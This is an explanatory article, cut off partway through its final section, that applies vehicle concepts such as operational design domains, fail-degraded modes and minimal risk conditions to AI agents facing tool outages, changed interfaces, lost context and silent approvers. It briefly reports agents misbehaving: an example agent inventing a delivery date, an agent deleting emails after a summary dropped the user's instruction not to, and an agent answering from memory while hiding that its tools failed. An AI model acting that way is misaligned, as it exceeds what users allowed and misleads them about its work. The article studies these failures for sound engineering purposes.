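# Degraded conditions for AI agents: tool outages, changed interfaces, lost context and absent approvers

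## What an operating domain is and what an agent depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a database search or a payment system, which it can call to carry out a task. It depends on those tools working, and often on a person approving its actions before it takes them. An agent is working under degraded conditions when it still runs but something it needs is missing or broken.

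A customer-service agent at an online shop, for example, might have tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and passing cases to a colleague. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a manager has to approve anything above $100. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent calls the order lookup and gets a "service unavailable" error, but the refund tool still works. The agent could pay on the customer's word, try the lookup again in a minute, hand the case over, or ask her to write back tomorrow. It could also reply as though it had found the order and make up a delivery date. An instruction like "handle refunds according to shop policy" rules out the invented date but gives the agent little help choosing among the other options.

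### Operating conditions, for a vehicle and for an agent

Engineers of automated vehicles start by writing down where and when the vehicle may drive itself. An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions it was designed for. ISO 14812, an international vocabulary of transport terms, gives the example of a feature that drives only on well-kept, controlled-access freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather.

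The best-known definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this definition leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and restates the idea in terms of sets. Each attribute of the vehicle's surroundings and operation has a set of possible values. For example, road type can be motorway, regional or rural, pedestrians can be present or absent, and speed is a number. The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, and the ODD is a subset of it defined by a short list of statements. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Each statement is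 either true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD only while all three are true.

Shakeri also points out that an ODD belongs to one particular vehicle system and changes whenever its sensors change. Presumably that includes a sensor breaking on the road as well as an engineer removing one. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, however lists a system failure and an exit from the ODD as separate triggers for the fallback. In the fallback, either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. This doesn't help if the vehicle doesn't notice the problem, so in *Defining the operating environment* the University of York asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle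 detects when its conditions no longer hold.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model across every conceivable use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying "vehicles" in general. Similarly, she argues, an assessor should first define an AI system's operating envelope, including the application, the people involved and the interfaces through which harm could arise, and then assess each intended use separately. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a similarly named "operating envelope specification" for vehicles, which builds on the ODD.

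For a software agent, the operating envelope is the stated tasks, actions and conditions within which it may act. In Shakeri's format, the refund agent's envelope might look like this:

- request = refund
- days since delivery ≤ 30
- amount ≤ $100, or manager's approval = yes

The agent can check the delivery date and the amount only by looking up the order. When the lookup is down, the agent can't tell whether "days since delivery ≤ 30" is true or false, and a list of true-or-false statements has no way to represent that. The developer could add the line "order lookup = working", but then an outage would put the agent outside its envelope for every request, including the many refund questions that don't require an order number.

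### How a tool-calling agent works

The model in an agent produces text and nothing else. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, manages its context and asks for approvals. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop drives the refund agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and the customer's message.
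2. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a structured request for a tool, for instance the name of the order lookup plus an order number.
3. If it is a request, the harness runs it against the shop's order system.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a reply with no tool request in it.

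Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes how the model receives a description of each tool and the results it returns, but never the code behind it. So if the order system goes down, the model sees at most a few words about it in the next prompt.

A dependency is anything outside the model that the agent needs for its task. Tools are the obvious dependencies, but the model service, the context and the approver are also dependencies, and each can fail in its own way.

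**Tool schemas and MCP.** A tool schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's name, its parameters and their types. For the refund tool, it might specify an order number (text, required), an amount (a number, required) and a reason (text, optional). The model writes its requests to fit the schema, so a schema that no longer matches the real tool leads to requests that the tool rejects or, worse, accepts but processes incorrectly.

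Many agents get their schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. The shop puts an MCP server in front of its order system, and an agent with an MCP client can ask the server for its list of tools and call them. Announcing the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server's tool list may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, five minutes in the specification's example, so an agent can work for a while from an outdated list. Acting on a change notice can require a lot of extra computation in a long conversation because, as Bolin explains,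 a new tool list mid-conversation can stop the model service from reusing its earlier computation.

A model's **context window** is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Each tool result is added to the prompt, so a long job can fill the window. Codex deals with this through compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. For the refund agent, the shorter list could leave out the $100 rule or the fact that the agent has already paid this customer.

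MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, should return an identifier, which the model has to include in its later calls. If the identifier drops out of the context, the basket still exists on the server, but the agent has no way to refer to it.

**Approval requests.** The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but developers can leave these out. The July 2026 version also lets a tool stop partway to ask the user for input. The server returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In Codex, the harness adds instructions to the prompt about when to ask the user for permission to run a command. All of these mechanisms need someone to respond. If nobody does, the call is neither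 approved nor denied, so the developer has to decide beforehand what the agent does in that case.

**Rate limits and error codes.** A rate limit caps how many requests a caller may send in a given time, and the MCP specification requires servers to apply one to tool calls. A service that refuses a call usually returns a three-digit web status code. OpenAI's *Error codes* explains what the common codes mean for calls to its models, and a shop's order system could well return the same ones.

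| Code | Typical cause | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | The access key is wrong, expired or revoked | Someone supplies a valid key |
| 429 (rate limit) | The caller is sending requests too quickly | Waiting and slowing down |
| 429 (no credit) | The account's prepaid credit has run out | Someone adds credit; retrying is useless |
| 503 | The service is overloaded | Usually a brief wait |

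A 429 error can mean that the agent should wait a moment or that it must wait until someone pays the bill, and only the detailed message that comes with the code shows which. Error codes also differ between providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a customer who reaches a self-imposed spending limit mostly gets a 400 (bad request), whereas OpenAI returns a 429.

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the internet standard that introduced code 429, allows a server to specify how long the caller should wait. Its example is 3,600 seconds. A nightly batch job can wait an hour, but a customer in a chat window probably can't. The standard doesn't require servers to use the code. Under heavy load, a server may drop the connection instead, leaving the harness with no message to pass on.

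### Faults, failures and how long they last

A fault is the underlying cause of a problem, and a failure is the wrong, late or missing service that the agent gets as a result. In the shop example, the expired access key is the fault and the 401 response is the failure. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the older engineering of dependable computer systems and applies it to the point where an agent's request meets a tool. (Standards vary in their wording. Khlaaf, following an international software vocabulary, puts a third term, "error", before the fault in the chain.) The distinction matters for agents because the remedy depends on the fault, but the agent can observe only the failure.

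An explicit failure produces an error message. If the order lookup returns a 503, the harness can pass that message to the model, but it may not do so. MCP distinguishes failures inside a tool, which are returned as ordinary results with an error flag, from protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist. Under the specification, clients should give the model the flagged results and may give it the protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for programmers, goes further and describes a protocol error as one the model never sees. So if the shop renames its lookup tool overnight, the harness gets a clear error message that may not reach the model.

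In a silent failure, the call appears to succeed but the result is wrong, stale or incomplete. For example, if a lookup reads from yesterday's copy of the database, it misses a refund made this morning, and the agent pays the refund a second time. A search can also fail by returning an empty list, the same result it would return for someone who had never bought anything. MCP lets a tool publish a schema for its output, and clients should check results against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but yesterday's data passes because its fields and types are correct.

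A call can also hang and never return an answer. Iannillo and colleagues call this a "silent drop", which is a little confusing because "silent" can suggest a failure that looks like success, whereas a hung call doesn't appear to have succeeded. The agent keeps waiting unless the harness has a time limit, in which case the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout as an explicit failure.

Persistence is how long a fault lasts, and it comes in three kinds:

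- Transient faults clear by themselves. The order system restarts, one lookup fails, and the next one works.
- Intermittent faults come and go. The lookup fails for a few minutes whenever the shop is busy, recovers, and fails again at the next rush.
- Permanent faults stay until someone repairs them. The access key has expired, and every lookup returns a 401 until an employee issues a new one.

An agent can't tell from a single 503 error whether a fault is transient, intermittent or permanent. Retrying makes sense for a transient fault but is pointless for a permanent one. If the fault is intermittent, a retry can succeed and mislead the agent into planning its next five calls around a tool that is about to fail again.

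### One boundary or several modes

Four kinds of fault matter most for agents of this sort. Tools fail or hit their rate limits. A tool's description, schema or behaviour changes after the developer has built and tested the agent against it (interface drift). The harness truncates the context and drops a rule or a fact. The human approver doesn't answer.

For each of them, whoever writes the operating envelope can either set a single boundary between permitted and not permitted, or define degraded modes, in which a system with an impaired dependency keeps working under tighter limits. With a single boundary, the refund agent is outside its limits when the order lookup is down, so it stops and hands over. With a degraded mode, it might continue to answer questions about the returns policy and record the details of claims, without paying any refunds.

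A single boundary is easier to write and test, but it stops a good deal of harmless work. Degraded modes let that work continue, though the developer then has many more cases to think through. An agent with four dependencies that each either work or fail has sixteen combinations, without counting partial failures such as a slow lookup or a partly lost context. Both designs work only if the model or the harness detects that a dependency has failed. If the lookup returns yesterday's data without an error, the agent continues in its normal mode under either design.

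## Theory from vehicle engineering: limited operation after a fault

A vehicle is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h when dirt covers part of its forward sensor and halves the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. On a strict reading of SAE J3016, the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), because the road, the weather and the traffic haven't changed.

J3016's other trigger for the fallback is a system failure that affects driving, which covers broken equipment. FAME's *DDT performance-relevant system failure* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the ISO vocabulary's definition. "DDT" stands for the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating the vehicle. A failure counts if it prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of that work on a sustained basis, whether the malfunction is in the automation or in another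 vehicle system, such as the brakes.

The distinction matters to crash investigators because a vehicle that drove into fog it was not designed for has a different problem from one whose sensor failed in clear weather. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, therefore asked the US road-safety regulator to make companies report the two kinds of problem separately, along with any request for human help and any use of remote assistance.

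Like many partial faults, the dirty sensor doesn't fit either trigger well. The vehicle hasn't left its ODD, and it could still drive reliably at a lower speed, so whether the fault counts as a system failure depends on the speed assumed.

### Why engineers linked faults to the operating domain

Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, defines the ODD as the domain over which the vehicle can operate safely. J3016 defines it as the conditions a system is designed for, which stay the same until somebody changes the design. Under Colwell's definition, the ODD depends on what the vehicle can see and how hard it can brake at the moment, so dirt on a sensor makes the ODD smaller.

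An ODD limit such as "speed at most 108 km/h" already rests on an assumption about equipment, since it is only sensible if the sensor sees far enough ahead for the vehicle to stop. When the sensor loses range, the limit loses its justification, even though the vehicle still meets it. (Shakeri's observation that an ODD belongs to one particular set of sensors leads to the same place.)

The other reason for the link is that stopping can be dangerous. If every fault triggers the fallback and no person takes over, the vehicle has to head for a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines the purpose of this condition as reducing the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats that definition. It does not specify where the vehicle should stop.

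A January 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticises the term as ambiguous. People use it both for the best stop that this particular system can manage and for the stop that one should expect of a working system in the same vehicle and on the same road. The post proposes separate names, "attainable" and "expected" minimal risk condition, and tests them on three cases:

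- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver of any kind could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is both the attainable and the expected condition.
- A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road. The vehicle again stops in its lane, and again nobody could expect better.
- The vehicle hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane. That may be the best it can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder, so the automation has failed.

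Without the distinction, the definition becomes circular. A J3016 Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a Level 3 system may need a person to take over. Suppose a car's automation can only stop in its current lane. If "minimal risk" means whatever the system can achieve, this car always achieves it and so qualifies as Level 4, and no Level 3 systems are left. The post proposes a minimum requirement that doesn't depend on how good the automation is, which is that the vehicle should stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

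Like a car that stops in a traffic lane, a software agent can create a hazard by stopping at the wrong point. If the refund agent from the shop example halts after paying a customer but before recording the payment, the next agent to pick up the case may pay the customer again.

### Restricting the domain while driving

Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, presented a way to keep a partly broken vehicle driving. The vehicle carries a representation of its ODD and narrows it to match what its equipment can currently do. The result is a restricted operational domain. For the dirty sensor, the process runs like this:

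1. Health monitors check the components. One of them reports that the forward sensor now detects obstacles at 60 m instead of 120 m.
2. A manager converts the report into tighter limits, here a lower maximum speed.
3. Another monitor compares the vehicle's situation with the restricted domain and finds that 108 km/h is now too fast.
4. A supervisor picks the mode. It can let the vehicle continue at the lower speed, or bring it to a minimal risk condition if no permitted way of continuing exists.

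The second step needs a rule that turns a sensor's range into a speed. Colwell's concept doesn't depend on any particular rule, but a simple one is that the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it can see. The stopping distance d is

d = v·t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while braking. Solving for the speed gives

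v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s² (values chosen for illustration), the permitted speeds are:

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 120 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| 60 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 30 m | 13 m/s (47 km/h) |

Halving the range cuts the permitted speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a city street with a limit of 50 km/h, the same fault changes nothing, since the vehicle was already driving below 72 km/h. On a road with a minimum speed of 80 km/h, the vehicle has to leave the road or stop. The thesis describes the main benefit of the approach as fitting the vehicle's response to its circumstances and the functions it has left.

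When the sensor loses half its range, the vehicle is still travelling at 30 m/s. It needs one second to react and two more to brake to 20 m/s, and it covers 80 m in that time. For those three seconds, it is unavoidably outside its restricted domain, and an obstacle that appeared 60 m ahead could be too close. The supervisor therefore needs rules for entering a degraded mode as well as for driving in it.

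The later steps all depend on the first. If a sensor has lost half its range but still reports a range of 120 m, the domain is not reduced, and the later steps use the wrong range even though they work correctly themselves.

Colwell implemented the approach on the university's research vehicle as a proof of concept and reports "promising directions for future work". The implementation is evidence that engineers can build such a system, but not that it makes driving safer.

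### The adaptive operational design domain

In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center later proposed much the same thing under another name, without citing Colwell. They object that the usual concept is static, because a system is either inside its ODD or outside it, and engineers have no process for a system that is gradually getting worse. Their adaptive ODD specifies the conditions in which an impaired system is designed to operate. If the vehicle can't find a suitable set of conditions in time, it may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

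Their example is a braking system that loses part of its force. The vehicle can then either drive more slowly or keep a longer distance from other traffic, but the two options aren't interchangeable. Suppose a fault halves the illustrative vehicle's deceleration to 2.5 m/s² but leaves its sensor range at the full 120 m, and the vehicle is following a car at 108 km/h that can still brake at 5 m/s². Before the fault, a gap of 30 m was enough to cover the reaction time. The gap now has to be 120 m, because the vehicle takes longer to stop than the car ahead. That gap protects it if the car brakes, but stopping for a stationary obstacle would take 210 m, well beyond its sensor range. To stop within the 120 m it can see, it has to slow to about 80 km/h, whatever gap it keeps.

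Mut and colleagues argue that continuing to drive can be safer than stopping somewhere unknown or dangerous, including on the emergency lane. This is plausible for a motorway, but their paper is a two-page outline with no test results, so it doesn't show how often driving slowly with weak brakes is safer than stopping.

In his slides, Mut distinguishes what a system can do from what it may do. In his example, the system functions safely with braking forces from 0 to 3 kN, while its ODD covers only 0 to 2 kN. A fault that lowered the capability to 2.5 kN would reduce the margin but leave the ODD unchanged, whereas a fault that lowered it to 1 kN would require a smaller ODD. Mut has the developer determine the capability and a third party control the ODD. An ODD that changes during driving is therefore hard to approve, because the third party can't review each new version as the vehicle computes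 it. The third party would presumably have to approve the method of computing it instead.

An adaptive ODD still has an inside and an outside at any given moment, so it differs less from a single boundary than it first appears. Let h be the health of the vehicle's components and R(h) the set of situations in which the vehicle may drive in that state of health. R(h) is the full ODD when everything works and some subset of it when something breaks. A design that treats every fault as a reason to stop is the special case in which R(h) is empty whenever any component is impaired. Similarly, the line "order lookup = working" empties the refund agent's envelope whenever the lookup is down.

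### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Engineers have terms for how much a system can still do after a fault, but they use them inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature and found many papers that use "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" without defining either. Among those who define "fail-operational", some mean that the system carries on as normal, while others mean that it keeps working just long enough to reach a safe stop.

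Stolte and colleagues define the terms by whether the system has a fault, whether it can remain in a safe state, and whether and how well it still provides its specified functionality. A system is in a safe state when it poses no unreasonable risk. Nominal performance is the performance expected of the system without faults.

| Term | Safe state | Specified functionality | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
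| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | No | May or may not continue | Not applicable |

The vehicle with the dirty sensor is fail-operational if a second sensor covers the full 120 m. It is fail-degraded if it continues safely at 72 km/h, and fail-safe if it parks in a place that poses no unreasonable risk. The paper's own example of fail-degraded behaviour is the "limp home" mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed.

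The same fault can get different labels at different levels of a system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the steering wheel. After a fault, motor A shuts down and applies no torque, so motor A is fail-safe. The label for the steering depends on motor B. Suppose the steering needs 10 units of torque for nominal performance. If motor B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only 6, but that is still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

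The same ambiguity applies to the refund agent. When it stops paying refunds but still answers policy questions, its refund function is fail-safe, but its customer service as a whole is arguably fail-degraded. A developer who calls an agent "fail-safe" therefore has to say which part is fail-safe and after which fault.

Stolte and colleagues insist that a label applies to a system only with respect to a specific combination of faults. If engineers overlook one combination, that is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. An agent with four dependencies has 16 combinations to check, and a system with 20 possible faults has more than a million. Engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which cuts the list to 20 but leaves out cases where two or more occur together.

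The taxonomy also bears on whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. The draft standard ISO/DIS 21448 treats it as one, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report, because a vehicle can do everything its designers intended, come to a stop, and still pose more risk than society accepts. By their definitions, a vehicle that stops in fast traffic may be fail-unsafe even though it has reached its minimal risk condition.

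### What the 2026 UN rules require after a failure

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Countries that joined the agreement behind the global regulation are expected to start writing some or all of it into national rules or explain in writing why they won't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Regulation No. 185 instead supports vehicle approvals that participating countries recognise from one another.

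Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in a treaty notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within the six-month period ending at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for this regulation.

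Both sets of rules cover driving in nominal, critical and failure situations. So does the accompanying guidance, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The rules also replace the term "minimal risk condition" with the more modest "mitigated risk condition". They distinguish automated features that need a fallback user, a person ready to take over, from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT explains that if the fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Features with no fallback user must do so without first asking a person to take over.

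According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and on what the system can still do. This is close to the "attainable" condition from the Stanford post and has the weakness the post described, since a less capable system gets an easier target.

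In April 2026, SAE proposed guidance under which features must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the operational design domain, whether or not they have a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal. But SAE pointed out in a separate proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stop location. The regulation also doesn't require a manufacturer to report that a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in such a place.

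GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, lists the ways a feature can respond to failures as fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, and the removal of automated driving functions. Removing some functions while others continue is effectively a degraded mode. The amendment lets the manufacturer choose among these responses. A proposal from July would similarly judge a vehicle against its manufacturer's own plan. The vehicle would have failed to reach a mitigated risk condition if it didn't move to a safe state in the way set out in the manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. This rewards manufacturers for planning their responses in advance, but it also lets them write the standard they have to meet.

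Several questions remained open after the vote. In September 2026, the UK submitted a paper on how to define the mitigated risk condition and what a vehicle must do once it has reached one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Canada proposed requiring the system to select a condition as well as attempt to reach it. In an October paper, the UK raised possible requirements for vehicles that expect remote support and don't get it, as happened to Waymo's robotaxis in the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

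### What carries over to agents

Vehicle engineering has a coherent design for limited operation after a fault. When a fault is detected, the system adopts a stated set of tighter limits. These limits determine its mode, and it stops if no mode fits. A developer can write out the same design for an agent and check it for gaps and contradictions before building anything. But there is little evidence that the design works even for vehicles, and none of these authors tested a software agent.

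Some of the assumptions also fit agents badly. Stolte and colleagues presume that the engineers have specified the system sufficiently and fully considered its technical limitations, leaving only faults to handle. Their definitions therefore don't cover a language model that invents a delivery date while every tool is working. ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard they build on, counts only injury and damage to health as harm. A wrongly paid refund causes neither, so the shop would have to decide for itself what counts as an unreasonable risk.

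The largest gap is in the manager's step, which turns a fault into a limit. Basic physics gives the vehicle a speed limit of 72 km/h for a sensor range of 60 m. The refund agent has no such formula for deciding whether day-old order data should lower its $100 limit to $50, $10 or $0. Its developer would have to choose a number, perhaps from records of past refunds, and then test whether the agent does better with that lower limit than without it.

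## Comparing sensor faults with tool faults

A vehicle gets information about the road from its sensors, much as an agent gets information about orders, files or bookings from its tools. When a sensor or tool goes wrong, the system has to act with missing or false information. The table pairs five vehicle faults with the closest agent faults.

| Vehicle | Agent | What the likeness explains |
|---|---|---|
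| Dirt blocks a sensor | A tool that reads data returns errors | A missing reading leaves a question open. It doesn't mean that the road is clear or that the customer has no order |
| A sensor is miscalibrated | A tool returns a wrong result without an error | Every later step can work correctly and still lead to a wrong decision |
| A replacement part has new characteristics | A tool's interface changes | The system can fail with every part working, because engineers tested a different combination |
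| The vehicle loses its track history, the record of how nearby objects have been moving | The harness truncates the context | The current input can look complete when something important has gone from it |
| The fallback driver or remote assistant doesn't respond | The approver doesn't answer | Silence is neither yes nor no, so the developer has to set a time limit and a default |

This conceptual comparison can help researchers choose which faults to test and sort the results, but it provides no evidence about how agents behave.

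### What the pairs have in common

A vehicle with a blocked camera can't detect whether a pedestrian is ahead, just as the refund agent can't check its 30-day limit while the order lookup is down. Either system could still do work that doesn't need the missing information, which is the idea behind the restricted operational domain.

Both faults are also hard to classify. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) collected nearly 30 reasons an automated vehicle might have to stop. They list a sensor hardware fault as a failure inside the operational design domain (ODD), but a lack of reliable sensor information as a way of reaching the ODD's limits. A dirty camera or a lookup outage could fit either category.

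Engineers have a ready-made list of the ways sensors give wrong readings. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a paper on testing vehicle software, uses eight types of sensor fault: gain, offset, stuck-at, delay, noise, packet loss, drift and spike. Several have obvious counterparts in an order lookup. A gain fault multiplies every reading by the same factor, as a tool does if it returns cents where the agent expects dollars. A stuck-at sensor repeats one value, as a tool does if it returns a stored answer that never updates. A developer could use the list to think of silent failures to test.

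*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a tool fault that resembles a miscalibrated sensor. In a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, an agent screened new customers against a UN sanctions list. A misconfigured rule for converting names to the Latin alphabet dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and the agent missed two matches. A workshop can check a sensor by pointing it at a target at a known distance. The bank could similarly test its screening by regularly submitting a made-up customer whose name should produce a match.

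An interface can also change while its description stays the same. In an experiment with a network of agents, *MeshHeal* (2026) replaced the strong model behind two of them with a weaker one halfway through 504 tasks. The two agents kept their identifiers and declared abilities, so their descriptions did not reveal the swap. A vehicle can have the same problem when a new part is fitted in an old housing.

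The similarity between lost track history and truncated context is weaker. If a vehicle loses its record of a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, it can estimate her speed again within a few readings once she reappears. A rule that drops out of an agent's context may never come back. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a user told an agent not to delete any email and to wait for confirmation. A shortened version of the conversation left out this instruction, which the agent could not have recovered from the mailbox, and the agent deleted three messages.

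Kröger and Brettin's account of remote operators is useful for the case of the absent approver because it covers people who respond badly as well as people who don't respond. An operator may have several vehicles to look after, and may have to act suddenly after a long stretch with nothing to do. Most of what the operator sees comes from the stranded vehicle itself, just as an approver often relies on a request the agent wrote. If the lookup gave the agent a wrong delivery date, the request probably contains the same date, so the approver's check isn't independent of the fault.

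### Where the comparison breaks down

Many of an agent's tools change things, whereas a vehicle's sensors only take readings. An agent "books, transfers, writes, and deletes" (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026). If the refund agent asks the payment system to send $40 and gets a timeout, the request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. A vehicle also acts on the world, for instance by braking, but its wheel sensors soon show whether it is slowing down.

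Retrying is the natural response to a failed read, but retrying a payment could pay the customer twice unless the payment tool recognises the repeated request. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) therefore requires a payment agent to find out what happened before doing anything else. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) warns against treating even a successful call as proof that anything changed, and its example travel agent watches for the e-ticket to arrive by email.

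Sensors and tools also differ in who controls them. A carmaker chooses its sensors and would normally test a new one before fitting it. An agent's developer often depends on tools that belong to other companies, which can change them without notice.

Sensor engineers can also often estimate how frequently a part will fail. Khlaaf points out that hardware techniques rely on measured rates of random failure, while software failures are systematic and originate in the design. The bank's naming rule would have kept missing the same kinds of name until someone corrected it, rather than missing a random share of customers. A second copy of the tool would not have helped, because it would have contained the same rule.

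Sensor faults and tool faults also differ in how they reach the part of the system that decides what to do. A vehicle's fault monitor can send a code to a program with a fixed response, while an agent's harness usually sends text to the model. According to *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), the standard agent kits from OpenAI and Anthropic pass every tool failure back to the model, which then chooses a response.

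The model may reason well or badly from a tool's error message. In one example in *C-World* (2026), an agent searching Spanish legislation got a "503 Service Unavailable" message and tried the same tool again with a narrower search. In another, an agent looking for flights got "404 Not Found" and switched to a different tool. Iannillo and colleagues quote an agent that was refused access to one tool and wondered, "maybe cannot use tools?" Another agent in their study relied on its own knowledge and answered accurately, since the subject was a well-known conference. They worry that a reader of such an answer cannot tell that the agent got nothing from its tools.

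One advantage of reading faults as text is that a model can make sense of an error message that no programmer anticipated. But agents don't always use the information they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that most of the records already contained evidence that would have stopped the error if an agent had used it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents do use such evidence.

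Vehicle engineers can use a simple, verified controller to override a complex one, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) discusses this arrangement but describes it as an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures can come from their own reasoning. Part of the idea carries over easily, since a harness can refuse any refund above $100 that lacks a manager's approval, whatever the model writes. But it is much harder to write a simple program that recognises an invented delivery date.

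Physics also limits how wrong a sensor can be without anyone noticing. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m in a tenth of a second, so if its reported position jumps by 50 m in that time, the reading is wrong. Tool results have few such limits, since a kettle can cost $40 or $400 and a customer can have no orders or fifty. The harness can reject a delivery date that comes before the order date, but if the lookup returns another customer's order, every field may look normal.

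An agent has no momentum, and this makes stopping cheaper. A vehicle at motorway speed needs a long distance to stop and may end up in a traffic lane. The refund agent can stop between two tool calls, and usually the worst result is a customer who waits longer. But some tasks are dangerous to leave half done:

- An agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 6,000. If it was deleting the old records as it went, neither database is now complete.
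- An agent has bought a non-refundable flight and put a hotel room on hold until 6 p.m. It stops to wait for approval, which arrives at 7 p.m., after the hotel has released the room.

Restarting can be difficult for both kinds of system. Kröger and Brettin found that existing regulations and standards give little guidance on how a vehicle should resume driving after a minimal risk condition, beyond requiring confirmation that the cause is gone. The agent moving records has to confirm that the database works again and also establish which records it had already moved.

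### Published definitions of an agent's envelope

Tuan and Sanyal's paper, from June 2026, gives one of the more explicit definitions of an operating envelope. It defines the envelope of an agent A as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts:

E_A = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial technology company.

- **Π, the permission boundary,** is the set of actions the agent may take. This agent may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and escalate a case, but it may not approve loans or make trades.
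- **Σ, the domain scope,** is the set of subjects it may reason about, here money-laundering rules, customer identity checks and sanctions.
- **Φ, the safety properties,** must hold in every run. For instance, the agent must always verify a customer's identity before it accesses an account.
- **Γ, the governance constraints,** are the regulations that apply to its decisions.
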